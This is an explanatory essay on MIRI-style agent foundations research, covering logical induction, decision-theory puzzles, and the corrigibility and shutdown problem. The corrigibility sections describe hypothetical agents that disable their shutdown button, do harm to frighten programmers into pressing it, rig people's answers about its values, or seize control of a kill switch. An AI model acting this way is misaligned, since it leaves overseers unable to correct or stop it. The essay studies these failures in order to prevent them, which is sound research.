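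Demski was also exploring a more orthodox approach, in which a reasoner treats each new proof as evidence and updates by Bayes' theorem. His *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that a troll can manipulate such a reasoner with correct proofs. Suppose the reasoner is computable and unsure of a sentence x. There must be some theorem T that it considers at most 50 percent likely given x. Otherwise one could use its probabilities to sort provable sentences from refutable ones, which no computation can do. The troll shows it a correct proof that x implies T. The update rules out the cases where x is true and T is false, which hold at least half of x's probability, but none of the cases where x is false. So the odds of x fall by at least half.

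Someone who starts at even odds on x drops to one in three after one such proof, and below one in a thousand after ten. The troll can then do the same to "not x" and raise the belief again, without ever saying anything false. Demski worried less about malicious outsiders than about a reasoner that misleads itself by its choice of which proofs to look for. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* he went on to doubt the assumptions behind his approach. *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) later gave a way around the theorem.

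### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues turned the gambling idea into an exact definition. Each day, a reasoner publishes a list of probabilities, which serve as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50 percent means anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. A trader is a rule for placing orders based on the day's prices. It exploits the market if its holdings can grow in value without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Gains and losses are judged by every assignment of truth values that fits the proofs so far. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit, where "efficient" has its usual meaning of running in polynomial time.

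If the market keeps charging 15 cents for a share that pays $1 if the nth digit of π is a 7, for very large n, a trader can profit by selling one share for each digit. It collects 15 cents every time and pays out $1 about once in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents, or about $50 over a thousand digits. If it limits its outstanding bets, its losses stay bounded while its winnings grow forever. If the price were 5 cents, it would buy instead. So the price has to approach 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digits. In that case, a trader would use that method, and the market's prices would have to come to reflect its predictions.

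The proof that logical inductors exist also describes how to build one. For any trader, one can find prices at which it places no orders, because the definition requires orders to change continuously with prices. The algorithm combines the traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and publishes prices at which the supertrader doesn't trade.

The criterion answers both of the agenda's questions, at least in the limit. Prices converge, because if they kept swinging, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. They converge whatever order the proofs arrive in, so Demski's troll can't prevent it. The final prices form a consistent probability distribution over complete theories, which answers the question about impossible possibilities. For a prior, one can start a logical inductor with no axioms and then condition it on Peano arithmetic, which gives another logical inductor.

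Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted such a reasoner to have. They designed the algorithm to satisfy two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten others followed. They had to give up Gaifman's demand. An inductor that uses PA comes to expect that no search of any computable length will find a contradiction in PA, but it never becomes certain that PA is consistent. In the shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues concede that the way a logical inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

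Logical inductors also learn to trust themselves. Roughly, an inductor learns to give a sentence a probability of at least 80 percent, conditional on its future self giving that sentence more than 80 percent. Löb's theorem prevents a proof system from having that kind of general trust in itself. But the result is narrower than the agenda's goal for self-improving agents, because it covers only the beliefs of the same algorithm after more computing time, not the actions of a different successor.

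The algorithm's guarantees also hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and it cannot select which questions to give computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". In October 2016, a month after the paper came out, Soares called the result serious progress on "two (maybe three)" of the big problems. That seems fair if he meant the agenda's problems, since the paper answers both questions on logical uncertainty in principle and makes a start on self-trust.

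### An agent that searches for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein had thought a theory of logical uncertainty was necessary for a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would follow if a fixed algorithm made a different choice from the one it makes. Garrabrant and colleagues described their result on this point as "interesting but unclear".

Forum members had already tried to get counterfactuals from proofs, one of two approaches Soares and Fallenstein discuss in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. In proof-based updateless decision theory, or "modal UDT", the agent knows its own source code and its world's. It looks for proofs of statements like "if I take action 1, I get 10", starting with the highest payoff, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

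An "if" statement with a false first half is automatically true, so if PA could prove that the agent won't take action 1, it could also prove that taking action 1 yields any given utility. Early versions of the agent guard against this by "playing chicken" with the universe, which means taking any action they find a proof they won't take. With this rule, no such proof can exist as long as PA proves only truths. The search order in modal UDT has much the same effect.

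Fallenstein found a problem that this safeguard makes worse. The agent gets:

- 10 if it takes action 1 and PA cannot prove that it won't;
- 5 if it takes action 2;
- 0 if it takes action 1 and PA can prove that it won't.

If PA proves only truths, the last case never happens, so the agent should take action 1. But modal UDT takes action 2, for the following reason:

1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0".
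2. The agent can easily prove that action 2 pays 5, so its search never goes further than that. It will take action 1 only if it first finds a proof that action 1 pays 10 or 5.
3. Such a proof would contradict the one in step 1 unless the agent doesn't take action 1. Together they would prove that it doesn't.
4. By the rules of the problem, action 1 would then pay 0.

If PA proves that action 1 yields 0, then action 1 yields 0. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that action 1 yields 0. The agent finds no proof that action 1 yields 10, so it takes action 2 and gets 5.

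The agent has no sign that anything is wrong, because it can prove exactly one payoff for each action. But its proof about action 1 describes only imaginary situations in which it acts because of the safeguard. A stronger proof system avoids this problem, but one can construct a corresponding problem for that system too.

The example also counted against Garrabrant's conjecture that proof length could help identify genuine counterfactuals. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a simpler version. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so pays 10. If the agent took action 1, PA would therefore prove that the payoff was 10, and so that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the payoff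 would be 0. This is a short, valid proof that action 1 pays 0, although PA is in fact consistent and action 1 would pay 10.

### Decisions with a logical inductor

Replacing proofs with probabilities did not remove the difficulty. In 2017 Garrabrant described two major obstacles to using logical inductors for decisions. First, an agent never sees what would have happened if it had acted differently, so it may wrongly believe that the better of two options is terrible, never try it, and never find out. Second, nobody knew how to make an agent updateless about computations, so that it could act as it would have wanted to before it knew their results.

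Counterfactual mugging shows why one might want this. A perfect predictor called Omega asks an agent for $100 because a certain digit of π is odd. If the digit had been even, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 when the digit was odd. Before calculating the digit, the agent expects to gain $4,950 on average from a policy of paying. Once it knows that the digit is odd, paying loses $100.

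Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes to run the inductor for a short time and use its early beliefs to pick a policy. The policy is a program that chooses an action based on the inductor's beliefs after running much longer. The agent sometimes tries policies at random, so it eventually learns which option is better. The agent pays Omega as long as the early inductor cannot yet work out the digit.

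The same method handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The predictor puts money in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box and leave an open one containing a smaller sum. An agent that can simulate the predictor knows what is in the closed box and has reason to take both, so the predictor leaves the closed box empty. But if the agent picks its policy early enough, the predictor can work out the choice and respond to it, so the agent does best to commit to taking only the closed box.

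Demski himself called this "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight". The method depends on when the agent picks its policy. If it picks too early, its beliefs are still chaotic, and if it picks too late, it already knows what it needed to ignore. The agent also can't change its policy later, so the method doesn't explain how it could keep thinking about which policy to use.

No choice of timing helps with a problem called Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as a random experiment. If the agent can prove that crossing is bad, it will cross only as an experiment, so the troll will blow up the bridge and crossing will indeed be bad. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing is bad, so it never chooses to cross, though doing so would be safe. The same problem arises in Fallenstein's example, even though the agent here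 reasons with probabilities. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and one commenter doubted that it worked.

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) suggested separating out the easier cases. In the Newcomb problem, the agent itself gains by acting updatelessly. When Omega asks for money, only a version of the agent in a world that turned out not to exist would gain. A commenter objected that an agent expecting to meet Omega tomorrow would rewrite itself today to pay, so there was no point in studying theories under which it wouldn't pay. Demski replied that updatelessness in the original sense might be impossible to combine with logical induction. For a case where Omega's question is whether some large number is prime, he asked how many quick primality tests the agent may use before deciding.

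The same commenter also argued that an agent that relies on proofs, if it is too weak to calculate the answer, is also too weak to prove that the answer is hard to find. The commenter accepted that a logical inductor might guess this from experience, and suggested letting the agent think for a small fixed time and then choose a program to run in its place. But this is policy selection again, and it still depends on how long the agent should think first.

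A later comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* argues that the question of timing has no general solution, because an agent can't know which information to ignore unless it has already thought about that information or happened to start with the right beliefs. Demski had reached a similar conclusion about logical counterfactuals. He thought that an agent with more computing power sees a decision problem differently, and that no level of computing power gives the one correct account of what would have happened.

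Little had changed by 2025, when Demski, Hsia and Rapoport could only conjecture a link between their updateless agents and logical induction. The forum had a precise theory of belief about mathematics by 2016, but that theory has not led to the theory of counterfactuals that MIRI expected in its 2014 agenda.

### Would it apply to real systems?

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, questioned whether real systems would ever fit theories like these. He thought there was about a 20 percent chance that a mature version of MIRI's work on reliable agent design would significantly help people build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place. Taking other research into account, he put the chance at about 10 percent.

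Dewey knew of no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict or fix the behaviour of an actual AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate, but he had heard only that two accomplished machine learning researchers found it inspiring. He also suspected that any practical approximation of a theory would lose the properties that made the theory attractive. This worry applies especially to logical induction, because its guarantees cover so little of what happens in any realistic amount of time.

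Dewey also gave weight to the lack of enthusiasm among other researchers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student had reviewed MIRI papers for Open Philanthropy, which tentatively concluded from their reviews that the work could do little to reduce risk. Dewey made an exception for decision theory, where he was fairly sure MIRI had made a significant advance. He thought few academic philosophers had taken it up because of social dynamics and poor communication. For safety, he had more hope for training systems directly to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

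Soares replied that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas that the field already used. He thought Bayesian probability was a better comparison. It helps machine learning researchers justify their methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. He also warned that small early choices can be hard to undo. In the 1970s, for example, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still causing security holes decades later. Any system that reasons about the physical world has to deal with logical uncertainty, and Soares thought that people who understood how a system reasoned would be better placed to direct it. MIRI was studying the problem for these general reasons, not to prevent one particular disaster.

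Dewey's forecast of the technology has held up better, since today's leading systems are trained on human data and feedback. That does not show the training makes them safe, which was the other half of his argument. In 2017 he still wanted someone to work on the theory, partly because few others would. But he noted that academic researchers were much more interested in other parts of MIRI's agenda, particularly corrigibility.

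## Can an agent be designed not to resist correction?

Research on corrigibility assumes that programmers will get an agent's goals wrong. An agent with the wrong goal still has a reason to protect that goal, because the agent would achieve less of it if someone replaced it with another. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' corrections despite this incentive. They also want it to be honest with its programmers, to repair or at least report broken safety measures, and to build only corrigible agents.

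They reject two obvious fixes. One is to penalize deception, but then the agent has a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The other is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. An agent told to maximize people's inner satisfaction might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

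### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues reduce correction to a single button. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They need to combine the two so that the agent:

1. shuts down if someone presses the button;
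2. has no incentive to prevent a press;
3. has no incentive to cause a press;
4. builds subagents and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

An agent that switches from one function to the other when someone presses the button can still have an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 1, and the programmers are 50 percent likely to press the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected value is 5.5. If it can disable the button and lose only 1 by doing so, it gets 9, so it does. If shutdown is worth 100 instead, the agent does better if someone presses the button, and it might do harm on purpose to frighten the programmers into pressing it.

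### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong had already proposed a way to balance the two sides. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. A clever AI would simply take control of the explosives or the guard, so he suggests making it indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility is:

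- U_N, the normal utility, if nobody presses the button;
- U_S + f, the shutdown utility plus a compensation, if someone does.

The compensation f is the normal utility the agent expects if nobody presses the button, minus the shutdown utility it expects if someone does. With the numbers above, f = 10 − 1 = 9. A press then gives the agent 1 + 9 = 10, the same as it would get without a press. If normal operation becomes worth 50, f rises to 49.

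This agent does shut down when someone presses the button, because the compensation doesn't depend on its last action and so can't change which action is best. It won't give up any value to make a press more or less likely, but it also won't give up any to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Leaving out the code that stops the machines on command saves a little time, which raises the value of normal operation to 10.1. Shutting down while the machines are still running is terrible, say −100. The compensation is then 10.1 − (−100) = 110.1, so the agent expects 10.1 with or without a press, and it leaves out the code.

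The other failure is that the agent can gain by having the button pressed when it gets bad news. If it gets 10 when a coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, it expects 5 from just watching the coin. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the outcome without a press is worth 10. The compensation makes tails worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that people press the button for it.

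Soares and colleagues thought a better treatment of counterfactuals might fix the second failure, but they thought the first was central to the method. They also saw a conflict between the fourth and fifth conditions, because it is unclear how much of its normal work an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. MIRI held workshops on the problem, and the participants included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody found a really good solution.

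### What the forum added

Fallenstein's forum digest of 21 March 2015 lists fifteen posts on corrigibility and related ideas about control, twelve of them by Armstrong. In one of the other three, Fallenstein responds to the physicist Max Tegmark, who had asked whether *every* way of combining the two utility functions must go wrong like this. Fallenstein argues that the question is either trivial or not yet mathematical. If "pursue the normal goal until someone presses the button" means what it means in the paper, it determines every action the agent takes, so any other utility function that meets the demand produces the same behaviour, including the arm. If it means something else, one first has to decide which meanings are acceptable, and no theorem can settle that.

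Fallenstein also explained why indifference goes wrong. Before the button can be pressed, the agent chooses exactly as if it were certain that nobody would press it. So it can buy a lottery ticket, build a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins, and then act as if it were sure to win. Yudkowsky called this an "infinite improbability drive".

Armstrong pointed out that his original proposal was different. In it, the shutdown signal travels through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing, and the agent changes its goal only if someone presses the button and the signal gets through. The agent's compensation is based on the case where someone presses the button and the wire fails. Fallenstein agreed that the lottery trick no longer seems to work as long as the agent can't influence the wire. But this agent acts as if the signal will never get through, even if the true chance of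 failure is one in 10^100. So it would make sure that someone presses the button after betting a businessperson that the wire will fail. The agent would receive ten times everything it owns if the wire fails, but it would almost certainly have to pay the businessperson everything it owns because the signal got through.

Armstrong (2015), in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, turned the wire into a general method. The designer picks a random event that the AI can't affect, such as a chaotic process or an unrevealed recorded result, and makes the change of goal depend on it. The case where the event goes the other way then defines what would have happened without the change. Christiano objected that the agent's behaviour would then depend on what people do in extremely unlikely situations. If a button that works 99.9999 percent of the time fails, its owners will probably panic and turn the machine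 off anyway. *humans get different counterfactuals* describes the same weakness for an AI whose start signal fails. People might decide that all their models are wrong, or just switch the AI on again. Christiano preferred to use events that are reasonably likely.

### Low impact

Several of Armstrong's posts are closer to domesticity, the agenda's problem of low impact. In one, an agent builds a second agent, knowing that random noise will alter the second agent's goals before it starts. Armstrong hoped the first agent would then build an agent that pursues its goal to some extent but not to extremes.

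*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives a general formula, U = u − μR, where u measures success at the agent's task, such as making paperclips, R measures the agent's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily that impact counts. The paper caps u at a level that is fairly easy to reach, so that no amount of success can outweigh a large penalty.

Armstrong and Levinstein define R by comparing the world with one in which the AI never started because a signal in a wire happened to fail. The two worlds will differ in many trivial ways, so they suggest describing each by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable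 voter, whose vote happens to decide an election for Alice. If nobody could have predicted this, her chance of winning was 50 percent with or without the AI, and the penalty is zero. If the AI campaigns for her and raises her chance to 90 percent, R is at least 0.4. With μ at 100, the penalty is then at least 40, while the task is worth at most 1.

They also propose measuring impact by how easy it would be to detect later. If nobody can tell today whether a particular person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact.

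Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI could take over the world and set every measured fact to any value it liked, so the penalty has to stop it before it gets that far. The baseline also relies on a rare failure in a wire, which raises the same worry about how people would react. An agent with no impact is useless, so the designers also need targeted exceptions for the effects they want. Even so, the proposal states the agenda's question precisely, which the agenda had not done.

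### Obeying and learning

Indifference only removes a reason to resist correction. Yudkowsky wanted an agent with a positive reason to accept it. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes such an agent as reasoning about itself from the programmers' point of view. It would see itself as incomplete and possibly flawed, and regard outside correction as good.

On the forum, Jessica Taylor tested whether an agent could get this attitude from uncertainty about what people value. She worked through several models of the person the agent learns from, and none produced a corrigible agent. If the person knows their own values perfectly and knows about the agent, they should write those values down as a program, which no real person can do. If the person doesn't know about the agent, it has to learn by watching them, and might set up moral dilemmas for them to face. If the agent can examine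 the person's brain, it may learn enough to predict all their future answers and no longer need the person. That is safe only if the programmers got the learning method right from the start, and corrigibility is supposed to protect against their mistakes.

Christiano replied that an agent could simply learn how people want it to behave. The agent should have little trouble learning that people would rather it accept corrections than take someone apart to find out what the corrections would have been. The puzzle arises only if the agent is supposed to care about nothing except people's ultimate goals. He doubted that one could necessarily make such an agent corrigible, or that anyone needed to. Taylor agreed that learning these more practical preferences was a good way to get corrigible behaviour, and planned to work on how an agent could represent them.

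*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) later supported her worry. An agent that is learning what people value has a reason to obey a shutdown command, because the command is evidence about which actions are good. Carey gives examples in which a mistake in the agent's model of possible rewards removes that reason.

Armstrong's *Learning values versus indifference* shows how value learning and indifference fail in opposite ways. Imagine an agent that has to ask people whether it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can score 2 if the answer is cakes and 8 if the answer is deaths, and it considers the answers equally likely. If it acts without asking, its best guess is worth 4 on average. If it asks first, it expects 5, so it has a reason to protect the learning process. But if it can make sure that the answer is "deaths", it gets 8. In *cake or death toy model for corrigibility*,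 the agent can do this easily, because it can choose between 100 people who will say "cake" and one who will say "death". An indifferent agent expects the same score whatever the answer, so it has no reason to rig the answer or even to ask the question.

Armstrong tried to combine the two by adding a compensation that would remove the bias and keep the desire to learn, but couldn't get it to work. A commenter attributed the bias to the agent treating people's words as the truth about its values. An agent that treated them only as evidence would gain nothing by manipulating them, but nobody knew how to write down the model of the world it would need. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) reports a full solution to the manipulation problem for agents that keep a probability distribution over utility functions, but adds that nobody yet knew of a general agent with the required features.

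### The second agenda

In 2016 MIRI published a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which carried over several of these problems. In it, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues ask how to align much more capable versions of the learning systems that already existed. They give the example of a system that plans a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators would be happy for it to rent computers, but not to fill the world with robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere.

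| Topic | Question |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | How can a system notice that its training data don't settle a new case? |
| Robust human imitation | How can a system learn to imitate people doing difficult tasks? |
| Informed oversight | How can a system help an overseer judge its work? |
| Generalizable environmental goals | How can goals refer to the world and not just to sense data? |
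| Conservative concepts | How can a system learn concepts that leave out very unusual examples? |
| Impact measures | What gives a system a reason to avoid side effects? |
| Mild optimization | How can a system stop when it has done well enough? |
| Averting instrumental incentives | How can a system lack the usual reasons to deceive people or compete for resources? |

Taylor and colleagues take ambiguity identification directly from the 2014 agenda and treat corrigibility as part of averting instrumental incentives. Impact measures, another of their topics, continue the work on domesticity. Taylor and colleagues leave out the largest part of the 2014 agenda, the design of highly reliable agents.

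In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* (2016), a public question session that October, MIRI reported that half its research team had started on the new agenda. Soares said MIRI was splitting its research time between the two agendas. He attributed the split to new researchers with their own views, not to a change of strategy. He, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had drafted the first agenda when they were MIRI's only full-time researchers. Corrigibility was not among the five big open problems he listed as priorities, which suggests that it now belonged mainly to the new agenda.

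Someone asked why MIRI was moving into machine learning if it wanted to do work that others would neglect. Taylor replied that these particular topics were still neglected, and that she would find it hard to think about alignment without thinking about how to train systems with feedback.

### Claims to have solved it

Koen Holtman has made the most ambitious claim to have solved the shutdown problem. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), he describes a safety layer that makes arbitrarily advanced utility maximizers corrigible. He defines six mathematical conditions, five of them taken from Soares and colleagues, and proves that his agent meets them in "a large set of non-hostile universes".

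After reading only the abstract, Yudkowsky said he would be very surprised if the paper did what it claimed. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, doubted that the conditions captured what makes corrigibility hard. He asked how an advanced agent would tell a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman replied that any press should stop the agent, since an accidental stop does less harm than a system that misjudges an emergency. He intended his safety layer only to reduce the risk, and he advised against building a system that redesigns its whole way of reasoning.

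Holtman and Turner were partly addressing different questions. Soares and colleagues offered their conditions as minimum requirements for corrigibility, so an agent could meet all of them and still not be corrigible in the sense Turner cared about. Holtman's restriction on self-redesign also excludes the systems that worried MIRI most.

In 2025 a LessWrong user argued more modestly that indifference "fully solves the narrow problem" of changing an agent's goal without giving it a reason to control the button. In the user's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If Alice presses a button, he has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. At that moment, a device works out how long each journey would take from where he is. If the bridge is 20 minutes away and the cathedral 30, it adds £10 to his reward to make up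 for the extra 10 minutes.

The device calculates the payment at the moment of the press, so it also handles the case of the coin and the arm. If the coin has already landed tails, normal operation is worth nothing, so the agent gets nothing from a press and has no reason to build the arm. But, as the LessWrong user acknowledges, Bob won't spend even one minute on a route that would take him close to both places. This is the same failure as with the building machinery, so the solution is complete only if the narrow problem leaves out the fourth condition.

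*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* suggests that this kind of failure is hard to avoid. It proves that no agent can robustly combine a weak form of indifference to shutdown with sensible choices between actions that make shutdown equally likely. Bob seems to be an example, since his route doesn't affect whether Alice presses the button, yet he still picks the one that leaves him unprepared if she does.

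In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call corrigibility "anti-natural", meaning that it works against the machinery that makes a system good at general problem-solving. They expect the difficulties seen in toy models to be even messier in real systems. That is a reasonable guess, but the theorems about indifference don't establish it because they cover only particular agent designs.

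### Recent proposals

Shallow Review, an overview of AI safety research, still lists corrigibility as an active theoretical topic, with nine papers. One 2025 proposal is to train agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent might prefer earning $10 in a week to earning $5 in a week, but would have no preference between running for a week and running for a year. Under some further conditions, it provably ignores how likely each length of time is when it makes decisions, so it has no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown. Like the agents Fallenstein criticized, it ignores real probabilities in its decisions, but its designers intend this and argue that the agent can still be useful.

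A different approach keeps the agent's safety goals separate from its performance reward, with a proof that the safety goals take priority even when the agent has learned them only approximately. The same work shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will remain safe after it is hacked, although checks over a limited period are possible.

Max Harms proposes training an agent whose only goal is corrigibility, instead of trying to add corrigibility to another goal. Wilbin explains in a summary of an interview with him that a goal such as curing cancer creates pressures against corrigibility. Harms argues that corrigibility is a simpler target than human values, and that a near miss might be recoverable because the agent would still help people correct it. In 2025, a year after he proposed the idea, he still basically believed in it, but thought it almost certainly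 wiser not to build such a system until people were better at alignment.
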